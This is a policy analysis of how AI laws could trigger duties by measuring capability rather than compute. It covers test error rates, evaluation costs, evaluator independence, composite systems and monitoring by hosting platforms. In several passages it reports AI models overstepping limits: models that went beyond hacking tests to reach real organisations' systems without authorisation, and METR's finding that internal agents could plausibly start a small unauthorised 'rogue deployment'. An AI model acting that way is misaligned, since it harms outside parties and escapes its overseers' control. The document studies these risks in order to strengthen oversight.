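The table compares several ways of running the 50 per cent test. It assumes that results are independent and that all setups of a system have the same true rate. "Wrong trigger" is the chance that a system with a true rate of 45 per cent is caught, and "missed" is the chance that one with a true rate of 55 per cent is not caught.

| Procedure | Runs | Wrong trigger | Missed |
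|---|---|---|---|
| One setup, 100 tasks | 100 | 18% | 13% |
| One setup, 1,000 tasks | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Best of ten setups, 100 tasks each | 1,000 | 87% | almost 0% |
| Best of ten setups, then a fresh test of the winner on 100 new tasks | 1,100 | 16% | 13% |
| Best of ten setups, then a fresh test of the winner on 1,000 new tasks | 2,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Best of ten setups, 100 tasks each, pass mark raised to 59% | 1,000 | 3% | 6% |
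| One setup, at least two passes in three separate 100-task tests | 300 | 9% | 5% |

The simplest way to reduce random error is to use more tasks, but long tasks are expensive to write and check. An expert would need 8,000 hours, or more than four years of full-time work, to attempt 1,000 eight-hour tasks once each. Running one setup on those tasks, at up to 50 million tokens per task, would use up to 50 billion tokens and cost up to $50,000 at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens. Ten setups would cost up to $500,000.

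Hardy and colleagues estimate that spreading the same number of tasks over more benchmarks would raise the reliability of general model rankings from 0.44 to 0.75. A trigger based on hacking ability could similarly use several independently written sets of hacking tasks, if enough good ones exist.

A fresh confirmation test reduces the risk that a setup scores well only because evaluators tried many and one got lucky. Evaluators search for the best setup on one set of tasks, stop changing it, and then measure it once on tasks they have not used before. METR already does roughly this. It says it chooses and adjusts the scaffold on a small development set, then makes six runs at each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. These should take a day, but equipment failures, faulty tasks and human review extend the process to at least one or two weeks. The confirmation tasks have to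 stay secret, and every use risks leaking them. A confirmation test also can't make up for a search that never found a good scaffold.

A margin can guard against wrong triggers or missed systems, but not both at once. Raising the pass mark to 59 per cent prevents most wrong triggers in the example. But if only one of a system's ten setups truly reaches 55 per cent and the rest are much weaker, the higher mark would catch the system only about a quarter of the time. The safety margin for later scaffolds lowers the pass mark instead. A legislator who wants both margins should state them separately, so that evaluators don't trade one for the other without saying so.

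Expert judgement can account for errors that no formula captures. A panel could compare results from several tests and read the records of failed attempts to see whether the model ran out of tokens or lacked the skill. It might find that a system scored below the threshold only because a tool kept crashing. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, suggest that technically skilled regulators could also grant quick exemptions to systems caught by mistake. But like the European Commission's designations, a panel's decisions would be less predictable than a score, and courts may find them harder to review.

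Retesting on set dates limits how long a low score can mislead. Brundage and colleagues would also have an audit's findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Scheduled retests alone can come too late, because a system may change between tests without getting a new name. After AISI tested Mythos Preview, it received a newer version of the same model, which became the first to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks.

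Retesting also makes a system more likely to reach the mark by chance. If the system with a true rate of 45 per cent takes a fresh 100-task test every six months for three years, it has a 70 per cent chance of reaching the mark at least once. A law could reduce this risk by making a first pass provisional. The company would have to cooperate with a larger confirmation test, and the heavier duties would begin only if the system passed again. This is sensible when the measurement is noisy, but it would delay safeguards for dangerous systems by several weeks.

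### Compute as a steadier measure

Training compute has few of these problems, because the count doesn't depend on prompts, luck or how hard anyone tried. The 30 per cent error that the European Commission allows in estimates matters only near the threshold. If a developer estimates its model at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP and the true figure is 30 per cent lower, the model is still above the European threshold.

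*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) argues that capability tests can't be the main trigger for halting dangerous training runs, because evaluators can only test for dangers they have thought of. A compute trigger covers a large model whatever its dangers turn out to be. The paper would still use broad capability tests to adjust the compute threshold as training becomes more efficient, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

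That arrangement keeps the steadiness of compute and corrects some of its drift for single models, but even an exact count can miss the danger of a composite system. The imaginary company's five linked models would fall below the European threshold at every check, whether the combined system could barely write an email or could break into a bank. More testing would eventually distinguish these two cases in a way that more careful counting could not.

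## Who runs the evaluations and who pays

A capability trigger can't apply until someone has tested the system, so the law must first specify who has to test. Requiring everyone to test would burden thousands of harmless products. The law could limit testing to suspected companies, but it would then have to define what counts as suspicious before there are any scores. BSA, a software industry association, raised a related objection to a new California law on AI verification, arguing that lawmakers should decide where independent verification is needed before they regulate the organisations that might do it.

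### Choosing which systems to test

Suppose companies offer 10,000 AI agents in a country and 20 of them are dangerous. At the earlier estimate of $50,000 in computing per agent, testing them all on a thousand long tasks would cost $500 million, or $25 million for each dangerous agent. If the test wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless agents, about 100 of them would set off the trigger, five times the number of dangerous agents.

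If a law requires testing only for suspected systems, regulators need grounds for suspicion that they can check in advance, such as the training compute of the models inside, the builder's revenue or the number of users. These are all proxies, like today's training-compute triggers. If a proxy picked out 500 agents, including 15 of the 20 dangerous ones, the cost of testing would fall to $25 million, but the other five dangerous agents would go untested, however good the test was. If the proxy were training compute, those five would probably be composite systems made from smaller models, which the capability trigger was meant to catch.

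A proxy based on features would suit composite systems better. The law might require testing any agent that can run commands on a computer and work for hours without supervision. That rule would also cover many ordinary coding assistants.

The proxy could instead be a cheap capability test. If every builder ran a $500 test and the best-scoring 5 per cent of agents went on to the full one, the total cost would be $30 million. But a cheap test allows only a small token budget, which can hide hacking ability, as it did in AISI's simulated attacks. The first test would therefore need easier tasks and a low pass mark, and someone would have to check regularly that it still predicted performance on the harder tasks.

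OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). That phrase does not specify whether a start-up that pays to use OpenAI's models and builds agents on them would have to test anything.

### What an evaluation costs

Staff can easily cost more than computing. If a team of six needed two weeks for each product, in line with METR's test suite, it could assess about 25 a year. At an assumed $400,000 per person for salary and overheads, the team would cost $2.4 million a year, or $96,000 per product. With the $50,000 for computing, one evaluation would cost almost $150,000. Testing all 10,000 agents once a year would take 2,400 evaluators and cost about $1.5 billion. Testing only 500 would take 120 evaluators, which is more realistic but still a lot for such a specialised field.

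Real budgets suggest that these assumptions are not extravagant. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. That money also funds monitoring research and incident investigations, so it can't be converted into a price per test. Developers also put in a lot of work. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report runs to 186 pages, according to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, and covers three kinds of catastrophic risk.

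Regulators have costs even before an evaluation begins. California's Government Operations Agency estimated in 2025 that enrolling AI auditors and handling complaints about them would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The estimate was for an earlier version of the bill and excluded the price of any audit.

Hacking tests also need secure containment, because evaluators switch off the safeguards that normally block an attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which its Mythos 5 model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations.

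Other evaluators have made comparable mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests built by the same outside partner. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so developers, a government institute and a private contractor have all lost control of hacking tests.

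A small firm would find containment even harder. If its agent runs on a rented model, the agent needs a connection to the model developer's servers, so the firm can't simply disconnect the test from the internet.

### Developers, government institutes and private bodies

The law could assign the tests to the company that built the system, a government institute such as AISI, or a state-licensed private body.

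| | The company itself | Government institute | Licensed private body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Complete for its own parts, but limited for rented models | By agreement, unless the law compels it | By contract, unless the law compels it |
| Expertise | High at large developers, often absent at small firms | High in security, but the institute competes with AI companies for staff | Varies, so the licence has to test for it |
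| Independence | None | Free of the company's money, but open to political pressure | Weak if the company chooses and pays the evaluator |
| Secrecy | Trade secrets stay inside the company | Can use classified information, but may publish little | Holds the secrets of several competitors |
| Cost | Falls on the company | Falls on taxpayers, or on companies through a levy | Usually falls on the company, sometimes on donors |

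Large developers have the best access and extensive expertise, but they have an interest in the result. This matters when a result is disputed, as happened with the early-warning threshold Anthropic set itself for risks from automated research and development, meaning AI systems that do the work of AI researchers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its models was low as of 15 July, but METR thought the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Under a capability trigger, a company that evaluated its own models could decide a question like this in its own favour without anyone else learning that the answer was uncertain.

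Government institutes are the natural choice to run tests that involve state secrets, such as details of weapons or undisclosed software flaws. They could also test small firms' products for free. AISI had access to Mythos 5 without its usual hacking safeguards, and an institute needs that level of access for a serious capability test. But to test an agent built on a rented model, the institute would need both the agent's builder and the model's developer to cooperate, because the builder can't switch off the developer's safeguards.

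Private bodies can grow faster than a government department and specialise in different risks, but they become targets for theft. In 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents in which attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. An evaluator that held unreleased models or trade secrets from several developers would need security close to the developers' own, which would raise the price of every evaluation.

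### Evaluators inside the largest companies

Since October 2026, Anthropic has given a team from METR access similar to its employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace. METR will publish its findings, which Anthropic can't veto, though it can require narrow redactions. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company also works with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early discussions with Hugging Face and others. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors.

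Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what it knows about its systems and what an evaluator knows. This could help with composite systems, because embedded staff can see the scaffolds and tools that a company uses internally as well as the models it releases.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and private information about how the companies used their agents. METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. This conclusion depends on the companies' monitoring as well as on the agents, so METR could not have reached it by testing the models alone.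 For risks from misalignment, METR now considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than tests of one model at release.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

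METR's willingness to publish disagreements with Anthropic counts against the idea that close ties have silenced it. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave after an unwelcome finding. Voluntary access can produce useful evidence for a capability trigger, but if the trigger depended on that evidence alone, a company could avoid the duties by ending the access.

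Six companies, including Anthropic, have also promised the White House that they will engage outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Anthropic describes the accord as allowing either auditors or evaluators. The difference matters for a capability-based trigger because an auditor might check whether a company followed its own safety procedures without measuring what any of its systems can do.

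### What outsiders could confirm

Outside reviewers have so far had quite different amounts of evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

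The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They did not think the report had done enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they were not sure that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The reviewers could find weaknesses in the company's argument, but they had no independent measurements to check it against.

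METR had much better access for its November work on automated research, but readers could see less of the evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was still free to publish its main conclusions about risk. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

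A regulator could not fairly impose duties based on evidence that neither it nor a court could see. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or a redacted report and giving the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Even a full report doesn't guarantee that the company has been honest with its evaluator. They define four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest. In January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible and placed the best current practice at the lowest.

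### California's rules for verifiers and auditors

California has begun to regulate private evaluators before requiring anyone to hire one. SB 813, one of two laws Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, directs the Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing risk and choosing suitable tests (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The agency must consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess.

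The companion law sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a covered audit without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An auditor may not seek a job with a company while auditing it. Legislators dropped a rule that would also have barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for moves in both directions.

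Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom shortened the timetable. California's *Executive Order N-9-26* sets deadlines of May 2027 for the verification criteria and December 2027 for the register.

SB 813 is unusually open to composite systems, because it covers any "AI system or model" and has no compute or revenue threshold. A start-up that sells an agent made from five open models could hire a verifier to assess the whole product. But the law expressly doesn't require any company to do so, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote it, calls the framework voluntary.

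The start-up would also gain little from an audit. Under an earlier version of the bill, if someone sued a certified developer over harm from its product, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

Under both laws, a covered audit assesses the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. A company that California's frontier AI law does not cover has no controls under that law to audit. California is creating a supply of auditors, but would need a separate rule to have them measure the capabilities of a small firm's agent. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that the laws are a first step towards future audit requirements.

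Those requirements may again start with the largest companies. Newsom's order asked officials to study embedding verifiers at all "large frontier developers", which the state defines by compute and revenue. The November recommendations he published go further and cover all AI companies. If legislators took "all" literally, the rule would apply even to firms that only build systems from other companies' models, and the state would need enough evaluators to test them.

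For now, evaluators' access depends on a company's size. METR's study covered four of the largest developers, and the embedded evaluators work at Anthropic and OpenAI. None of these arrangements gives an evaluator access to a small integrator, a firm that builds products from other companies' models. SB 813 would allow an assessment of such a firm, but the firm would have to request and pay for it.

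### Who pays the evaluator

SB 813 lets a verifier accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, if neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result. This rule prevents a bonus for a passing grade, but a verifier might still be lenient to be hired again next year. With a capability trigger, the temptation to be lenient is stronger than in many audits because a low score could exempt the client from the law entirely. Brundage and colleagues call for standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and for urgent work on other ways to pay.

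Donors pay for much of METR's work, which removes direct commercial pressure. But donors choose which projects to support, and they are unlikely to fund routine tests of thousands of commercial agents.

A levy would be a steadier source of money. According to the Legislative Analyst's Office, the proposed California ballot initiative would help fund a new state commission through registration fees and annual assessments on companies. The commission would certify independent evaluators. A levy protects independence best if the commission also assigns the evaluators. If each company still chose its own, lenient evaluators would get more work wherever the money came from. A levy based on revenue would also make large developers pay for tests of small firms' products, and they could reasonably object to funding their competitors' compliance.

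### The burden on small companies

An evaluation costs roughly the same whether the product has ten customers or ten million. A bill of $150,000 would be 0.03 per cent of a company's annual revenue of $500 million, but 30 per cent of a start-up's $500,000. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model, its software or its users can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. If the start-up had to repeat the full evaluation for four major updates a year, it would owe $600,000, more than its revenue. It might sensibly release fewer updates, including ones that fix security flaws, or leave the market to the large developers.

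Free public test suites would lower the cost of evaluation. METR has released Hawk, its software for running evaluations at large scale, and the intended users include at least one government unit. A small firm could use such tools instead of building its own testing system, though it would still need computing, staff and a safe place to run hacking tests. Public tasks may leak into the training data of later models, and a builder can tune its product to them, so they are better suited to the cheap first test than to the one that decides whether duties apply. A government institute could run that second test on secret tasks, at public expense, for the few products that needed it.

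Legislators could also exempt companies below a size limit. The $500 million revenue limit that the American states already use for their heaviest duties would exempt nearly every small integrator and leave most of the gap in place. A limit based on use would cover more of them, and the AI Act's figure of 10,000 registered business users is one possible model. Either limit works better for harms that grow with the number of users than for hacking, where a single customer with a capable agent could do serious damage.

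The law could exempt small firms from routine tests but let a regulator test any product, whatever the builder's size, after an incident or a credible warning. The regulator would pay for the test, and most small firms would never have one. However, the regulator might not hear about a dangerous agent with few customers until someone had used it to cause harm.

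## Testing systems that third parties assemble

Even with enough evaluators and money, a regulator could not test every system that people might assemble from the models and tools on the market, because there are too many combinations and each new model adds more.

### Counting the combinations

Suppose 20 models are available and a builder uses one, two or three of them. The number of possible sets is

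20 + 190 + 1,140 = 1,350

The builder can also switch each of ten tools on or off, such as a web browser or a command line. Ten such choices give 2^10, or 1,024, possibilities for each set of models, so the total is

1,350 × 1,024 = 1,382,400 setups

A choice of four prompts and three token budgets would raise the number of setups from 1.4 million to about 16.6 million. Even without those choices, testing each of the 1.4 million setups once would cost about $69 billion, at the earlier estimate of $50,000 in computing for a thousand long tasks. A 21st model would add 211 sets of models and therefore 216,064 setups, and an eleventh tool would double the number of setups.

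Evaluators could leave out most of these setups. If they tested only with all ten tools switched on, 1,350 setups would remain, at a cost of $67.5 million. This shortcut assumes that an extra tool never makes a system less capable, although an agent with many tools may pick the wrong one. If evaluators also tested no more than two models together, 210 setups would remain, at a cost of $10.5 million, but they would miss any system that needs three models.

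A harder problem is that evaluators can list only the parts they know about, and integrators write private tools and scaffolds and keep changing them. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Floridi, 2026) points out that a scaffold, or "harness", can change between releases, between runs and even during a run if the agent can edit its own tools. If a company updates its product every week and an evaluation takes two weeks, the result describes a version that customers no longer use. Some systems exist only for a single task, which ends before an evaluator could test them.

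Floridi proposes a standard record of which model ran in which scaffold, with the scaffold divided into eight components. This record would help a regulator judge whether an old test result still applies after a product changes. Existing AI laws require some documentation, but none prescribes a common record like this.

### A proof from a composite system

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary computer needs.

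According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the company developed the system itself and ran it on its own infrastructure, using instances of a non-public Anthropic model. The system completed a proof on the third day, and Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, accepted it. PSI then gave the system related problems, and while working on them it improved the original result twice. Swayne (2026), in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*, reports that PSI formalised both the original conjecture and the main theorem in Lean, which makes it unlikely that the system proved the wrong statement.

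It is much less clear how much of the success came from PSI's system and how much from Anthropic's model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, says he does not know. He was surprised that the conjecture was missing from a large batch of results OpenAI had published a few weeks earlier, because he assumed OpenAI had tried it. If it had, a strong model alone may not have been enough. But OpenAI used a different model, and Aaronson was only guessing that OpenAI had tried the conjecture.

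To separate the two contributions, researchers would have to run both models in both scaffolds, many times each. Invented success rates show what they might find:

| | Ordinary scaffold | PSI's system |
|---|---|---|
| Public model | 0% | 10% |
| Anthropic's internal model | 40% | 80% |

In this example, PSI's system adds 10 percentage points to the public model's success rate and 40 to the internal model's. Replacing the public model with the internal one adds 40 points in the ordinary scaffold and 70 in PSI's system. Neither the model nor the system has a fixed share of the success, because 30 of the 80 points appear only when the internal model and PSI's system are combined.

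Real comparisons can be just as hard to interpret. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 programming tasks, in Anthropic's own scaffold and in a neutral one. The model solved 48.8 per cent with Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0 per cent with the other, a difference well within the margin of error. But with Anthropic's scaffold it did 9 points worse on the 61 tasks that involved existing software projects and almost 24 points better on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, so the pattern needs a new test. If it holds, the scaffold's contribution depends on the task as well as on the model.

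Proving a theorem is not a dangerous capability, but a hacking system could be built the same way, with a small company's private scaffold around another company's unreleased model. PSI also used its system itself, so a system-level trigger that applies only to systems offered to others, like the one in the earlier comparison of four cases, would not have required anyone to test it. A trigger that covered internal use would have applied to PSI, but also to every office where someone has linked a model to a few scripts.

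### Choosing the duty holder

A useful duty holder can find out what a system can do, test it and stop its use. No candidate can do all three for every composite system.

| Candidate | Knowing the capability | Testing it | Stopping its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Knows the model well, but seldom sees other companies' scaffolds | Can test the model in sample scaffolds | Can close accounts for a rented model, but can't recall downloaded copies |
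| Integrator | Knows the design and purpose, but relies on the developer for facts about the model | Can test the whole product if it has the skill and a safe place to do so | Can change or withdraw its product |
| Hosting platform | Sees activity on its own servers, but often not its purpose | Can offer standard tests, but needs the customer's help to test a private system | Can limit or suspend whatever runs on its servers |
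| End user | Knows the task and sees the results | Seldom has the skill or equipment | Can stop only its own use |

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) similarly compares developers and deployers. Developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models. Deployers adapt the models to the settings where harm occurs, but they are often smaller and less technically capable. The paper concludes that placing the whole burden on either would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control.

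Systems assembled by third parties are hard to test partly because companies in an AI supply chain can see little beyond the firms they have contracts with. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) calls this limit the "accountability horizon". If a developer supplies a model to a software company, which supplies an agent to a bank, the developer may know nothing about how the bank uses it, and the bank may know nothing about the model's test results. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of integrated AI systems, adds that companies further down the chain lack good ways to examine the safety problems they inherit, because no rule settles what information and access they must be given.

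In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) propose giving the duty to assess a system to whoever controls it, shapes its behaviour and can foresee what it will do. For hacking systems, they argue, this is whoever builds the scaffold. European law does not clearly provide for scaffold builders, and the one-third rule for modified models does not cover them.

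Riegler and colleagues give three reasons why the AI Act's rules on systems do not clearly fill the gap. The rules apply when someone puts a system on the market or into service, which may never happen to a scaffold built for internal tests. The rule on substantial modification is written for changes to an existing high-risk system, but a scaffold-builder may start from a general-purpose model. The duties that do apply to integrators mainly concern information, not assessing dangerous capabilities. A court might interpret one of these rules broadly enough to cover a scaffold-builder, but the company could not be sure of that beforehand.

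A legislator could write a new definition instead. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) recommends creating a specific legal term where no existing one fits, and warns that an unclear boundary between models and systems leads to misplaced duties, duplicated work and gaps in enforcement. The law might define an "assembler" as anyone who joins a model to tools or other models and controls how they work together. It could then require tests only from assemblers who offer the resulting system to others, and place lighter duties on those who use it themselves.

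An integrator that sells a product is the best choice for the main testing duty, because only it can both test the whole product and change it. However, it needs help from the model's developer. The AI Act already requires some cooperation of this kind. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that if a company changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, the company becomes the system's provider and the original provider must help it comply. A capability trigger would need a broader version of this rule, because a new scaffold can make an agent better at hacking without changing its stated purpose.

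Riegler and colleagues would also have the developer publish its test results as a lower limit on what the model can do and state which prompts, tools and budgets it used. An integrator whose scaffold is better than the one in the developer's tests would then know that the published score may be too low for its product. They would also have the developer keep monitoring any model it serves from its own computers.

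A rule that made the developer responsible for every product built on its model would be simpler to enforce, because there are far fewer developers than integrators. But the developer would have to inspect thousands of customers' private scaffolds, including those of its competitors. It might then serve only large customers whose products it had the resources to check.

### Open models

A developer no longer controls the copies of an open model after releasing it, so Riegler and colleagues want the developer to test the model thoroughly before release, with strong scaffolds. These tests cover the model on its own and in the scaffolds the developer tries, but they do not show what the model adds to the open models already in circulation.

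Testing the main combinations would be affordable if evaluators kept the list short. Five leading open models can form 25 sets of one, two or three models. Testing each set once with all the tools switched on would cost about $1.25 million in computing, by the earlier estimate. A sixth model would add 16 sets, or $800,000. A government institute is better placed to do this than any one developer because it can choose the models and reuse earlier results when a new model appears.

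The best time for such a test is before the sixth model's release, when its developer can still hold it back. If evaluators find a dangerous combination among models that are already public, they can warn likely targets, and the regulator can impose duties on companies that sell the combination. Neither step affects people who run the models at home. The test would also miss combinations that include older or more specialised models outside the leading five.

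If a company runs an open model on a rented server, the server's owner can at least identify the customer. Ansari notes that a model on a user's own machine has no shared monitoring, and that policymakers would have to turn to hardware controls.

### Testing a few systems well

Evaluators could test every model in a few reference scaffolds, which are fixed sets of tools, prompts and control software, instead of testing all 1.4 million setups. One scaffold might be designed for programming, one for hacking, one for long research tasks, and one for having a second model check the first one's work. Testing 20 models in four scaffolds would take 80 tests and cost about $4 million in computing. Each new model would add four tests instead of more than 200,000.

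Reference scaffolds also make results comparable, since everyone uses the same software. Tests with them can't measure the gain from a better private scaffold, and Floridi reports that the same model's scores can be several times higher with one scaffold than with another. A safety margin covers part of that gain. The scaffolds would also become outdated, so evaluators would have to replace them regularly and retest the most important models each time.

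Integrators could help find the exceptions. A regulator might publish an inexpensive, harmless set of tasks with the reference scaffold's scores, and require any integrator whose product beats those scores by more than, say, 15 percentage points to report it. Many companies would already have these figures because they advertise such improvements. But a scaffold designed only for hacking might show no advantage on harmless tasks.

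To check what companies actually sell, evaluators could test the 50 most widely used agents each year, along with a random selection of the rest. If evaluators bought the products through ordinary accounts, companies could not easily prepare a special version for the test. However, ordinary accounts leave the safeguards on, so the test would measure what a customer can do with the product and could understate the ability of the model inside.

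Random selection is fairly weak when dangerous systems are rare. If 20 of 10,000 agents were dangerous, as in the earlier example, a random sample of 100 would include at least one only about 18 per cent of the time. If evaluators found none, they could be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3 per cent of all agents, or 300, were dangerous. Choosing the most popular products protects more users for the same money but misses an agent with a single criminal customer, and neither method covers systems that nobody sells.

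### Duties that begin with a dangerous result

A law could also impose a notice-based duty, which would require a company to act once it learned, from its own use or from a customer, a researcher or the regulator, that its system had produced a dangerous result. For example, if a customer showed that a small company's coding agent had broken into a practice network within an hour, the company might have 14 days to repeat the test with the model developer's help, and would have to restrict the agent's tools in the meantime. It would also have to tell the developer, since other products built on the same model might have the same ability.

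This duty suits systems like PSI's, which a company builds for itself and may change at any time. The builder is usually the first to see a striking result, and the duty would require nothing of those who build ordinary office software. But it also discourages companies from looking for danger, because a company that runs no tests receives less notice. Legislators could reduce that incentive by counting as notice what a company should have known, including published warnings about the model it uses. They would also need a quick way to check whether a notice is credible, or competitors could use false alarms to keep a product off the market.

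Incident reports can give notice of dangerous results that occur outside a test. Today's frontier laws place reporting duties on model developers, and the Hugging Face intrusion showed that these duties can miss a serious event even when a developer is involved. Extending the duties to integrators and hosts would bring in reports from people who can see the whole product or its activity. Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and they see how to sort reports by urgency as one of the main choices California faces in implementing its law.

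Ansari draws on medicine and aviation, two industries with long experience of such reports. Drug regulators collect reports of side effects from medicines in actual use. Most concern minor problems, so the system has to pick out the few severe ones. Because the regulator runs the system, a manufacturer can't decide alone which problems come to light. Ansari recommends two features of aviation's system. Reporting is kept separate from legal liability, so people have less reason to hide mistakes, and investigators are independent of both the airlines and the regulator.

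Composite systems make incidents harder to investigate because each company may report only its own part. Floridi's record would help investigators match the model, scaffold and tools from different reports. But even a complete report arrives after the system has done something dangerous, and an unnoticed incident produces no report.

### What hosts can record and stop

Hosts such as Amazon and Google run models for many customers, so they can keep records that cover thousands of systems without testing each one. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to govern models in use and rated fifteen of them "currently deployable". Ansari based the ratings mainly on product documentation from Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in May 2026. The major hosts already count the tokens in each request, link requests to an identified account, limit how much a customer can use, and suspend accounts. They also offer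 ways to restrict which tools an agent may use.

"Currently deployable" means only that the underlying technology is in commercial use, not that it is reliable enough for a regulator. For example, several platforms can produce reports on model evaluations, but no outsider verifies those reports. The ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater checked seven of the twenty, agreed exactly on five and differed by one step on the other two.

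Ansari considers two of the remaining five mechanisms achievable within about two or three years, two in need of research and one speculative. Three of the five would provide technical proof of which model produced an output, or that the model ran in a protected environment. Until hosts offer such proof, a regulator investigating a composite system has to trust the host's account of which models the system used.

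In Ansari's comparison, hosting platforms could use ten of the twenty mechanisms as main instruments, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for voluntary industry schemes. A regulator could therefore achieve more by requiring hosts to keep records and act on warnings than by watching every integrator itself. If a host were told that a combination of model and tools had become dangerous, it could look for customers who used both on its servers, restrict their access and ask them to test their systems.

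These measures work best against users with little skill or money. Ansari judged thirteen of the twenty adequate against such users, six against moderately capable users, three against the most capable, and none against a state-level organisation that runs its own systems. A host also sees only what passes through its own servers, so if an integrator rents models from three companies, each holds part of the record. A regulator would need legal power to combine the parts.

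Records also have to last long enough to be useful. In May 2026 OpenAI kept its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, while Google normally kept its logs for 90 days, or 60 for certain advanced models. An investigator who learned of an incident four months later might find nothing. Keeping logs longer would help, but they can contain private conversations and business secrets. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to the surveillance of communications and considers it unsettled how far privacy law permits such monitoring. A legislator could require hosts to keep account details, model versions, tool use and token counts for a year, and to delete the text of requests sooner. Investigators could then work out which parts a system had used, but often not what its user had asked it to do.

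## Combining compute, capability and company size

Few frontier AI laws rely on a single trigger. Some rules cover any system that meets at least one trigger, so adding a trigger can only bring in more systems. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a model counts as posing systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates it on other grounds. Other rules apply only when every condition holds, so each new condition can only remove systems. California, New York and Illinois take this approach for their heaviest duties, which apply only to companies above both a compute threshold and a revenue threshold.

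California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, used each kind of rule at some point. According to Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 defence of compute triggers, several versions covered models above a set amount of compute or spending, or with capabilities similar to those of models at the compute threshold. Critics feared that falling prices would bring ever more models above the 10^26 threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a later amendment therefore also required a covered model to have cost at least $100 million in compute.

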